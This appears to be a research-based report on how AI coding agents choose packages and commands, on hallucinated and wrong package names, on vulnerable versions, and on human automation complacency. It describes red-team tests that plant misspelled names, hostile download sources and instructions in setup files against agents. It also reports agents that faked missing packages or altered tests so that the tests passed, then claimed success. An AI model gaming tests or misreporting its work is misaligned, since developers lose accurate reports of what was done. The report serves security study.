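# How delegating the choice of packages and commands to AI changes developers' security checks and responsibility

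## What choosing a package or a command involves, and what delegation changes

Most programs contain a lot of code that their developers did not write. A developer who needs to read PDF files or draw charts usually uses a package, which is a bundle of ready-made code that someone has published. Third-party code that a program needs is called a dependency. *Technical Leverage in a Software Ecosystem* (2021) cites industry reports in which projects have about four times as much code from dependencies as code of their own, and concludes that software quality depends far more on the choice of libraries than on the programming.

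Until recently, a person made those choices. AI coding assistants now make many of them by suggesting code or commands for a developer to accept. Coding agents can also carry out their choices, because they edit files, install packages and run commands themselves. The general term for choosing a package, version, command, plugin or download source is resource selection. A person who selects a package also searches, reads and compares, and some of that work has always served as a security check. When an AI selects the package, some of the checking may move elsewhere and some may stop.

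### Packages, registries and install commands

Most packages come from a package registry, a public collection of packages that developers install by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can publish there, and an unclaimed name generally goes to the first person who claims it. To fetch a package, a developer types an install command into a terminal. For example, `pip install tabula-py` makes pip, the standard installer for Python, look up exactly that name on PyPI, download the files and put them where the program can find them. This process doesn't check whether the package suits the developer's purpose.

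Packages usually have dependencies, which have their own dependencies, so one command can install dozens of packages whose names the developer never reads. According to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026), the attacker who compromised axios, a popular npm package, published a clean package called plain-crypto-js, released a malicious version of it eighteen hours later, and made it a dependency of the compromised axios release. A developer who carefully checked only axios would have installed the malicious package too.

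A plain install command normally fetches a package's newest version, so the same command can install different code on Monday and on Friday. Version pinning, which means fixing the exact version, prevents that. Developers often pin with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package in the project, including indirect dependencies. It often also lists a hash of each package, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. According to the pip documentation's *Secure installs* page, pip can reject a file whose hash does not match, but only if the developer turns on hash checking. A lockfile will preserve a bad choice of package or version too.

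Installation sounds like copying files, and sometimes that is all it is. A "wheel", the prebuilt format for Python packages, runs no code while pip installs it, according to *Use “pip install” safely*, though not every package comes as one. Given a source package instead, pip builds the wheel by running `setup.py`, a program that the package's author wrote; the pip documentation's *setup.py* page sets out the steps. The npm counterpart is the install script. Until July 2026 npm ran the install scripts of every dependency automatically, although very few packages need one. Version 12 reversed that default: under the change in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), the scripts run only if someone has explicitly allowed them. (GitHub, the code-hosting company, also runs npm.)

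Code that runs during installation has the privileges of whoever gave the command. On a developer's own machine, that usually means access to the same files, passwords and keys. When GitHub (2026) announced a filter for package downloads in October, it described a growing number of attacks that harvest credentials at installation time, before anyone has run the package. The new npm default makes this harder, but it leaves two gaps. First, developers approve scripts with the command `npm approve-scripts` (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026), and an agent that can run commands can run this one too unless something stops it. Second, the package's ordinary code still runs with the same privileges once the program or its tests load it, which may be only seconds after installation if an agent goes straight on to run the tests.

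Other terminal commands run with the same privileges, often with no project page to consult. One line can delete a directory, or download a script from the web and run it. To check a command, a person has to read it, know what each option does and know who controls any web address it downloads from.

### What a careful person can check

Suppose a developer wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python. The package for this is `tabula-py`, but a model may well suggest `pip install tabula`. The mistake is understandable because programs import `tabula-py` under the name `tabula`. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, the package named `tabula` on PyPI was a formatter for plain-text tables, unrelated to PDF extraction, with no release since November 2012.

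Before installing anything, the developer could ask:

- Does the project need a new package at all, or would the language's standard library, or something already installed, do?
- Is this the right project? The description should match the task, and the project's own documentation should give this exact install name.
- Who maintains it, and what else have they published?
- How old is it, and when was the last release? A package that appeared yesterday deserves suspicion; one that has been silent for years may have no one left to fix it.
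- How many people download it or build on it?
- Does this version have known vulnerabilities? Public advisory databases list them.
- Does the licence permit the intended use? Some licences oblige a company to publish its own code if it distributes a product that contains the package.

The usual advice for AI suggestions is only to check that the package exists. This catches a package hallucination, a model's reference to a package that does not exist, unless someone has already registered the invented name in the hope that people will install it (slopsquatting). It doesn't catch `tabula`, which exists. A rule against very new packages would also miss `tabula`, because it is more than a decade old, and a vulnerability database lists packages' flaws, not whether they suit the task. Either reading the one-line description or checking the release date is enough to catch the error.

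These checks take little time for the packages that a developer names directly. Schipper found 121 install commands, covering 34 distinct package names, in a month of his own agents' transcripts. At a minute per name, the reading would take about half an hour for that month. The figure comes from one developer's laptop and excludes indirect dependencies, which no one could read through at that rate. Still, time alone does not explain why people skip the description.

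In this example, installing the wrong package probably wastes a few minutes of the developer's time and leaves a stray dependency in the project. If the owner of the package name had been hostile, the same command could have given them the developer's credentials.

### How developers chose before

Few developers ever worked through such a list. For *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 practitioners from 11 businesses and surveyed another 115 about what influences their choice. They identified 26 factors and described the process as ad hoc. Of the people surveyed, 62% rated a library's maturity and stability as highly influential, compared with 55% for ease of use, 51% for documentation, 45% for licence and 39% for security. Only 4% thought security had no influence, but developers who cared about it did not always check it. One interviewee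 said that vulnerability checks were important but that they did not do them up front. Another said that the team decided mostly on feeling. In the interviews for *TrustSECO* (2021), experts also wanted packages to be secure but mentioned no clear way to tell whether they were.

Still, a developer who looked at a library for other reasons saw things that matter for security. One interviewee in the study by Larios Vargas and colleagues considered any project without activity for a year dead and discarded it. That developer would have rejected `tabula` without considering security.

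Developers were even less careful when copying code or commands. The best evidence covers code snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, rather than install commands, though the habit seems similar. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 people, most of them students, four Android programming tasks and varied which sources they could consult. Participants who could use only Stack Overflow completed 67% of the tasks, but only 51.4% of their working solutions were secure. Those who could use only the official documentation completed 40%, and 85.7% of their working solutions were secure. Participants who could use any source started with the official documentation, but often pasted in a Stack Overflow snippet as time ran short. All participants were asked to think aloud, and in 79% of tasks they never mentioned security. The 14 professionals did no better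 on security than the rest.

Insecure code from Stack Overflow ends up in finished products. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, found security-related snippets from the site in 15.4% of the 1.3 million Android apps they searched. Of those apps, 97.9%, or nearly 200,000, contained at least one insecure snippet.

In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, Bai, Akgul and Mazurek studied developers whose published code matched insecure snippets. They surveyed 133 and interviewed 15 about how the code got there. Many described sensible precautions, such as tracing a snippet's logic or writing tests for it. But of the 12 interviewees who had used forums for the project in question, eight had not considered security, and one survey respondent wrote, "I try them out, if they work, I use them." After the interviewers explained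 the flaw, 11 of the 15 left their code unchanged. The study explains how such code spreads, but it cannot show how typical these developers were because it had no comparison group of developers who copied safely.

Most of these developers began with a search engine, so a ranking algorithm had already narrowed their options before they compared any. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) argues that code linked from the top results is the most likely to end up in products. The fair baseline for AI is therefore a hurried person with a page of search results, who opens a project's page mainly to find out whether the software works.

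### Four degrees of delegation

How much of even that remains depends on how far the developer hands the choice over.

In the mildest form of delegation, the AI suggests a package or command and the developer enters it. For example, a developer asks a chatbot how to extract tables from a PDF, reads the answer and types `pip install tabula`. The developer can still make every check on the list, but no longer does the search or sees the evidence it would turn up. One developer interviewed by Larios Vargas and colleagues described coming across libraries on web pages where people explained how they had solved the same problem. A developer who searches this way sees rival packages, dates and complaints without setting out to check anything. A chatbot's answer may include some of this, but it can also be just a package name.

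The developer then accepts the assistant's suggestion. Inside the editor, the assistant offers a block of code that already includes the import line, or shows a command beside a button that runs it. The developer no longer types the name, and so loses a small chance to notice it. One keystroke accepts both the package and the code that uses it. If the suggestion fixes a version, the developer accepts that too, often without having thought about versions.

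Before installing a package, an agent may show a permission prompt, which asks the developer to approve that one action. By then, the agent has already chosen the package and perhaps written code that uses it. The developer can refuse, which is a real safeguard, but is only approving or rejecting a line of text instead of choosing among packages. The prompt typically shows no description, release date or alternative. Some install commands don't name a package at all. For example, `npm install` on its own fetches everything listed in the project's files, including whatever the agent added a minute earlier. To check properly, the developer has to stop working and look up the packages. Someone who has approved fifty harmless prompts may not bother, a pattern that psychologists study as automation complacency.

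Finally, the agent installs the package or runs the command. It may do so without asking, either because of an allow-rule, a saved setting that lets it run a class of commands without asking again, or because it works in a mode with no prompts. The developer can then first see the package in the list of changed files, when its code may already have run. A command that changes no project file doesn't appear in that list. With `tabula`, the agent might well correct its mistake by trying `tabula-py` after the program fails. If that extracts the tables, the developer has no reason to find out that an unrelated package was installed.

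Agents now routinely make dependency decisions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 sets of changes that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects, and 45% of them added a package. The count does not show how many of these a person approved. A developer may also move through all four degrees of delegation in an afternoon, typing one command, accepting the next and letting an agent run the rest, so the degree describes an action better than a person.

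Some protection does not depend on the developer's attention. In October GitHub (2026) made local sandboxes generally available for Copilot, its coding assistant and agent. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a command can read, change or reach. It could keep a malicious package away from the developer's passwords, but it would not stop `tabula` from being installed.

### Three meanings of responsibility

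When a bad package is installed, "responsibility" can mean three things. The first is task responsibility, the duty to carry out a particular check, such as reading the project's page. The second is the power to stop the installation before any code runs. The third is accountability, the obligation to answer for the result morally, contractually or legally.

A developer working alone used to hold all three parts, but larger organisations had divided them among different people long before AI. Larios Vargas and colleagues report that developers often lacked the authority or knowledge to decide on a library, so an architect or technical lead had to approve risky choices. They also report that in financial firms, a security team might inspect a new library before anyone could use it. This arrangement can work well because it is clear who holds each part.

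Some of the people Bai and colleagues interviewed felt that security was, or should be, the job of a security department or an outside service. But nine of the 15 projects had a single author, so in many of these cases there was no colleague to take over the checks that the developer had given up responsibility for.

Delegating to an AI may or may not separate the security check, the power to stop an installation, and responsibility for the result. If an agent asks before it installs `tabula`, the developer can stop it but has probably not made the check, perhaps assuming that the agent did. The agent could have looked up the release date, but may not have. If the agent acts without asking, the power to stop it lies with whoever wrote the allow-rule, or with an administrator. GitHub, for example, lets organisations impose sandbox policies that their developers cannot weaken. Colleagues who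 find the stray package will still most likely raise it with the developer, who may never have seen its name. For every step from the model's suggestion to the running code, the question is which of the three has moved, to whom, and whether the person responsible for the result could still have prevented it.

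## How AI assistants choose packages, versions and commands, and how the choices fail

A language model names a package the way it writes any other text, by predicting piece by piece what is likely to come next, without looking the package up first. In an answer about fetching web pages, `requests` is likely to follow `pip install` because it does in many tutorials and project files. The model produces version numbers, command options and download addresses the same way. The likely name is usually the right one. When it isn't, the reader gets no hint, because a name the model has assembled from familiar parts looks the same as one that appeared many times in the training text.

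Models favour whatever was common in their training text. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models used popular libraries and overlooked less popular equivalents. It also describes a study in which models favoured particular cloud providers and sometimes replaced a service in existing code without being asked. Popularity is a reasonable guide to packages but a poor guide to versions, because more tutorials will have accumulated for an old release than for a security fix published last week.

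### What agents look up and what they leave to memory

An agent can go beyond its training text by searching the web, reading a project's documentation or querying a registry. Whether it does so depends a good deal on the tools each programming language offers. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning any package. One agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, neither ever declared an outdated version, mostly because both used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which look up the newest release. GitHub Actions, a service for automating jobs such as running tests, has no such command, and both agents wrote its version labels from memory. The labels were outdated in all 60 runs. A typical one was `actions/checkout@v4` when the current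 release was 7.0.1.

Across the six package systems tested, Opus declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%. Most of these cases involved GitHub Actions. Without it, the shares fall to about 10% and 22%. Much of the remaining difference between the models comes from Java, where Opus queried the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14.

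So the lookup is often a by-product of running the installer, not a deliberate check by the agent. It only finds the newest version of the package with the given name, so if the name is wrong, the installer will fetch the newest version of the wrong package.

### Invented names

AI assistants sometimes recommend a likely name that belongs to no package, a failure called package hallucination. The usual baseline comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

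Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow and the rest were requests written by a language model, split evenly between Python and JavaScript. The models produced 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of the package mentions in install commands and import lines were invented, and 2.2–3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. The second figure is lower partly because many answers mention no outside package.

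| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by the other because it declined, or returned no usable code, for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, now performs about as well as the commercial ones. But the commercial models have hardly improved on their 2024 average, and the best of the five only matches the best model of 2024, which invented 3.59% of its package names. Churilov tested no small open models, and they may well still be much worse.

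The numbers above come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026, which replaces all earlier ones. Those versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted packages published since then as invented. They also mishandled imports where the import name differs from the package name, as with `tabula-py`, so a correct import could look like a reference to a missing package.

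For the new version, Churilov first removed fragments of file paths, standard-library modules, names that no registry would accept, and known import names of real packages, then checked the remaining names against the live registries. A name counted as missing only if each registry showed it as absent through two independent routes, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package's creation date was later than the date the model had generated its name, the name still counted as invented.

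These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and import names were the largest single cause of the drop. The count probably still includes some correct imports, because the list that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 of them. The extraction also missed install commands for several other tools, which could make the count too low. The comparison with 2024 is inexact because the older figures have not been corrected in the same way and might fall too.

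Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found another source of error in measuring hallucination rates in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Python's built-in modules aren't listed in package registries, so a count that doesn't exclude them wrongly treats them as hallucinated packages. This inflated the measured hallucination rate for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points for the small open models in their study. Churilov checked for the same problem and found no affected names.

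All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. These names would be the most useful to an attacker, because registering one could reach users of several AI companies. Churilov suggests that the models overlap because the companies train them on much the same text, including tutorials that call packages by informal names, and because the models apply naming conventions too broadly. For example, `@ember/service` is a real module in the Ember web framework, but it cannot be installed separately. This name is harmless, since the `@ember` prefix belongs to the Ember organisation and outsiders cannot publish under it. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a real package.

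The list of shared names accidentally became public in April 2026, a day after Churilov had disclosed it privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, and it stayed public for six months. If attackers were watching for such lists to use in slopsquatting, they should have registered the published names faster than the unpublished ones. There was no sign of this, since about 1% of the names in each group were registered (1 of 104 published and 24 of 2,178 unpublished). But the sample was so small that only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%, would have been detectable.

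Of the 25 registered names, one hosted malware, which npm removed, and two held empty packages. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the tests, although the registries had already removed it.

### Invented names when the agent can look things up

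Churilov tested models that answered from memory. The study did not cover agents that can query a registry, though many developers now use them. No one seems to have measured a comparable rate of invented names for these agents yet. Sharma and colleagues measured outdated versions instead.

The nearest measurement is an older one, from the security company Trend Micro's report *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding* (Park, 2025). Park gave 100 web-development tasks to models without tools, then ran the ten tasks with the worst results by hand in three coding agents. The agents invented roughly half as many package names. Cursor, which was connected to live documentation and web search, invented even fewer, but still some. The agents may not account for all of the improvement, because tasks picked for unusually bad results tend to give better ones the second time. The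 tasks were also deliberately hard, and each included several requests for the "latest" libraries.

Research from 2026 gives only indirect evidence. *No More Import Errors* (2026) cites an analysis of eight agents in which import errors were the most common kind of error, at 23%, and every agent left some in its finished work. An invented package is only one of many possible causes of a bad import. Djire and colleagues tested eight small models in four programming languages, adding package information from the registry to the prompts. The share of invented packages fell in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. When they put made-up package names in the requests, the share rose by up to 45 percentage points. A developer who half-remembers a package name may therefore have the wrong name confirmed, at least by a small model.

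The installer reports an error when it receives an invented package name that nobody has registered. This error has served as a check that a person at a terminal could hardly miss. When an agent runs the installer, the error goes to the agent first. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied what agents can do next, using projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. In SetupX, a system that prepares projects to run, an agent using the Qwen3.5 Plus model got the tests to pass in all 16 runs, which it could do only by writing a substitute for the missing package or altering the tests. An explicit rule against substitutes reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. SetupX and a second system, Repo2Run, mostly still reported success.

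This is a small student project about real but unavailable packages. Still, if an agent did the same after an invented name, the developer would have a working test suite and no sign that anything had gone wrong. Matter found a fairly simple remedy in an agent built for the purpose. Two models produced no substitutes in 16 runs when they had a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem.

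### How often a team would meet a hostile name

If a team has ten developers and each developer's AI tools name 30 packages a month, close to the 34 distinct names that Schipper counted in one developer's transcripts, the tools will name 3,600 packages a year. At Churilov's rates of 3.6–5.0%, roughly 130 to 180 of those names would be invented, or about three a week.

The real number is probably lower. If looking names up halves the rate, as in Park's test, the team would see one or two a week. Everyday requests may also be easier than the test prompts. On the Stack Overflow questions alone, the models invented only 2.3–3.1% of the packages they mentioned.

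Hardly any of these names would be dangerous. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, one is known to have carried malware within six months. If the team's invented names were malicious at that rate, the team would encounter one every 13 to 18 years. If all 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, it would encounter one or two a year. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 20, and narrowing it much would require inspecting those packages rather than collecting better data on models.

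The calculation treats every name as registered for the whole period, which makes the result too high, because most of the registrations came weeks or months in. It also gives each name equal weight. This lowers the result, since a sensible attacker would register the names that models repeat most often. A suggested name does no harm until someone installs the package.

For a single team, then, an invented package name is nearly always just a nuisance. Registering such names can still be worthwhile for an attacker, because it is free and, even at the lower rate, a hundred thousand such teams would encounter between 6,000 and 8,000 hostile names a year.

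### Real packages that are the wrong ones

A wrong package name produces no error if a package with that name exists. Churilov excluded 161 such names from the count of invented names because the packages already existed when the models suggested them. That was correct for a study of invented names, but nobody checked whether those packages did what the answer needed. Much less is known about how often assistants recommend a real but unsuitable package than about how often they invent one. Because a model can lower its rate of invented names by recommending fewer packages, Djire and colleagues also tried to score usefulness. They compared recommendations with the packages whose descriptions best matched each task, but they acknowledge that similar descriptions are only a proxy for suitability.

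The `tabula` mistake, taking the import name for the package name, led people to install the wrong package long before AI. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) describe a deprecated placeholder on PyPI that has the import name of a popular machine-learning library. It had nearly 1.8 million downloads in 30 days, even though it includes an instruction to install the other package instead. Models also use names from one language in another. Park saw an agent use terms from JavaScript packages in Python, where the same name may mean something else or nothing.

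Near-miss spellings are a third route to the wrong package. Bagmar and Saraf tested this by planting wrong package names in the setup files of otherwise ordinary projects and asking agents to install everything. Each agent consisted of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Obvious misspellings fooled almost none of the nine model-harness pairs tested. Names that differed from the real one only in punctuation, such as a missing hyphen, fooled agents much more often. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided all 30 such names in both harnesses that ran it, while Cursor's agent avoided only two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided 19 in one harness and 25 in another, so a team cannot judge its exposure from the model's name alone.

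In 68 of the 91 failures on names, the agent noticed the problem only after it had run the install command. A late warning is better than none for a person reviewing a report, but it can't stop a package that runs code during installation from running that code.

The same agents were much less wary of instructions in the setup files than of instructions in error messages. When an error message in the program included an instruction to install a real but unrelated package, every agent refused in every run. In the transcripts, they reasoned sensibly that the package was not in the project's own list of dependencies.

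### Old and vulnerable versions

When models supply version numbers from memory, they supply old ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each import. The versions clustered tightly. For `requests`, which has more than 50 releases, three-quarters of the answers across all the models were 2.31.0. The typical version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended.

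About 11% of the versions did not exist. Most of these looked plausible, such as a three-part number for a package whose releases have four parts. An invented version makes the installation fail, but it is much less dangerous than an invented name, because only a package's owners can publish new versions.

A version with a known flaw is worse than one that doesn't exist, because it installs without an error. Wang and colleagues found that between 37% and 56% of tasks involved at least one vulnerable version. That count includes some flawed versions the models did not choose, because the researchers filled in the newest release wherever a model gave no version. In a second test, which asked for a separate list of dependencies, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 of its 2,728 library mentions, yet the study records 427 vulnerable versions for it. The first test is more reliable for this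 model, which gave versions for 95% of mentions there. In that test, 46% of its tasks involved at least one vulnerable version.

Most of the flaws were public before the models' training data ended, but prediction gave more weight to the many pages that mention the old version.

Agents working on real projects do far better than that. Singla and colleagues checked 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people against the vulnerabilities that were public at the time. Of the packages that agents added or updated, 2.46% had a known vulnerability in the chosen version, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was already available for 86.6% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.3% of the people's. The agents' vulnerable choices were harder to fix, because 37% needed an upgrade to a new major version, which may break existing code, compared with 13% for people.

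The study also subtracted the vulnerabilities each group introduced from those it fixed. Agents introduced 924 and fixed 826, for a net of −98, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975, for a net of +1,316. This is the most striking result but also the weakest comparison, because the study did not match the tasks. On average, a person's set of changes contained about ten dependency changes and an agent's fewer than two, so the two groups were evidently doing different work. If maintainers do the security upgrades themselves and give agents new features to build, people would have the better total even if agents chose versions just as well. The gap between 2.46% and 1.64% is also subject to this problem, but less so.

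*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) gives a more reassuring account using the same data. Of the 26,760 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) in the study, only 1.3% added a new dependency, and 75% of the added dependencies had a specified version. In earlier research on chat-style use, models mentioned versions in only about 9% of exchanges about libraries.

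The two studies' results differ largely because they counted different things. Twist and Zhang give the share of pull requests that add any packages, while Singla and colleagues count individual changes, and an agent that starts a new project can add dozens of packages at once. Twist and Zhang also didn't check whether the versions were safe, so an agent that specifies an exact version with a known flaw counts as careful in their study but as a failure in Singla and colleagues' study.

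That does not explain everything. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions by agents, whereas Twist and Zhang found 2,128 in the four languages they covered. Those languages account for four-fifths of the agents' pull requests, so the two studies probably also used different rules for recognising a new dependency. Twist and Zhang found additions in just 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which seems very low for languages whose developers are known for using many small packages. It is probably safest to read the 1.3% as a minimum.

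A package version that is outdated or unspecified is not necessarily vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues count every version but the latest as a failure, yet some of their agents deliberately chose an older release because the newer one would not run on the machine. The latest release can also be the dangerous one, as it was when an attacker compromised axios. A developer comparing versions could consider both compatibility and the risk of compromise, but an installer that fetches the latest release does not account for either, and a model working from memory tends to repeat whichever version was most common.

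### Packages the project did not need

A package can be real, current and suitable but still unnecessary. Tests will not reveal this, because the program works. An unnecessary package adds code to update and maintainers to trust, and more of both than the list of dependencies suggests. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) reports that a Python project for which an agent declares three packages typically loads 37.

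Nobody yet has a good figure for how often agents add unneeded dependencies. Singla and colleagues counted the dependencies agents added but could not tell whether they were necessary, so they propose a benchmark with tasks where the right answer is to add nothing or reuse what is already there. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) describes itself as the first study to measure unneeded dependencies in agent-written code. It records what a program uses while it runs.

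Some evidence suggests that agents don't add packages at every opportunity. Sharma and colleagues built each of their tasks around a popular package, and in 34 of 180 runs Opus finished without declaring it. Twist and Zhang found that the packages agents add are disproportionately testing and development tools, which often never reach the finished product. In 13% of the projects in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, the agent left out a package that the code imports.

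A missing package usually causes an error, but an unneeded one stays in the project until someone asks why it is there. When developers chose packages themselves, the person who chose it would have known the answer.

### Instructions copied from documentation

Sometimes the agent runs an install command from a project's documentation instead of making its own choice. This is usually right, since the maintainers know best how to install their own software. But outdated documentation may recommend a version later found to have flaws, or a download source that has since changed owners.

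Bagmar and Saraf tested the first of these with ten popular packages, each pinned to a version with a published vulnerability. Nine combinations of model and harness installed each package three times, and no agent declined in any of the 270 runs. Whether one should have is debatable, since quietly changing the version would defeat the purpose of pinning it. A warning would have been enough. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one in 28 of 30 runs in one harness and 15 of 30 in the other, always after installing. The other seven combinations never mentioned the vulnerability.

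The models could describe these flaws when asked. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to set up a project with one vulnerable package. It refused two times in ten, and ten times in ten when it was also told to check versions against known vulnerabilities.

Download sources caused more trouble. Some setup files list a package source in addition to the public registry, which is normal in companies with private packages. When the files listed an unfamiliar source on the internet, three of the nine combinations refused to install from it in every run, and the other six installed from it in every run. These setups were deliberate attacks, but an honest project would look much the same to the agent if an attacker had taken over its old source.

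Looking things up does not fix this if the agent's source is out of date. In two of the runs by Sharma and colleagues, DeepSeek consulted a Java package search service but got the wrong answer, because the service's index listed old releases as the newest.

Developers who leave installation to an AI assistant may not examine the evidence about a project first, and tests suggest that the assistant rarely does either. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, added digital signatures, statements of how the software was built, lists of its components and a notice of the official channels to copies of six research projects. The assistant opened any of this evidence before installing in nine of 1,920 trials with three models, and it never ran a command to verify anything. More capable models did no better in a smaller test, opening some of the evidence in one of 194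 trials.

The trials took place without a network connection, so the assistants could not have looked up a project's reputation online, and most developers don't check signatures themselves. But on this evidence, a developer who assumes that the agent has looked into a package before installing it is usually wrong. Bagmar and Saraf asked one of their agents, after it had installed a misspelled package, whether it had verified the package, and it described in full the checks it had skipped.

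## Why people check less when a machine usually gets it right

A developer who assumes that an agent has looked into a package is relying on a machine that is usually right, and is left with the job of noticing when it is wrong. Pilots and chemical plant operators had that job decades before programmers did. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, found that people often do it badly, but they still disagree about to what extent this is a failing.

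### The job that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that the remaining work can be harder than the original job.

People check less partly because their attention lapses. Citing laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

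The operator may also have no independent way to judge the machine. A company installs an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. A developer who asks an assistant for a PDF package because they don't know any is in a similar position, although they can look up the package it suggests.

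Skills also fade. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by running it. The operators of early automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that later generations would not have that experience. Similarly, a developer who has always let an agent choose packages may be less able to spot an odd package name than one who has spent years comparing them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training.

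Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can compensate for a fault and so hide it until it is too late to correct, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. The agents in Matter's study instead hid a failure when they wrote a substitute for a missing package and reported success.

### Watching a machine that never changes

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on industrial experience and other people's studies. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance. It reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator.

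*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report from the same group (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes this kind of experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four meters. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the problem on the meter and press a key. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

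For some participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of them and 9 for the other half. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

The people with the changing computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the steady computer caught far fewer, even though both groups had done equally well when they watched the meters without help. The steady computer's accuracy made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven of every sixteen faults were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. When the experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still did worse than the other group.

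The researchers' explanation is that people form a view of a machine early on and don't revise it if the machine seems to stay the same. Competing tasks also matter. In the 1993 paper, a gap in failure detection between steady and changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes, but only when people had other things to do. When watching the meters was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. A developer who reads everything an agent does is closer to the second situation, but much of the point of using an agent is being able to do something else while it works.

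A person's general attitude to machines is a poor guide to how well they will monitor one. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an experiment that used a questionnaire to measure how prone people were to complacency. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as more prone caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored as less prone caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

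### Following advice that the gauges contradict

In those experiments, the machine failed by missing something. An assistant can also fail by recommending the wrong thing. A person who follows that advice instead of looking at the evidence shows automation bias. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested both kinds of failure.

In a flight simulation, eighty students followed a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

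| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for the students without it. (The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but the report's averages give 59%.) The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

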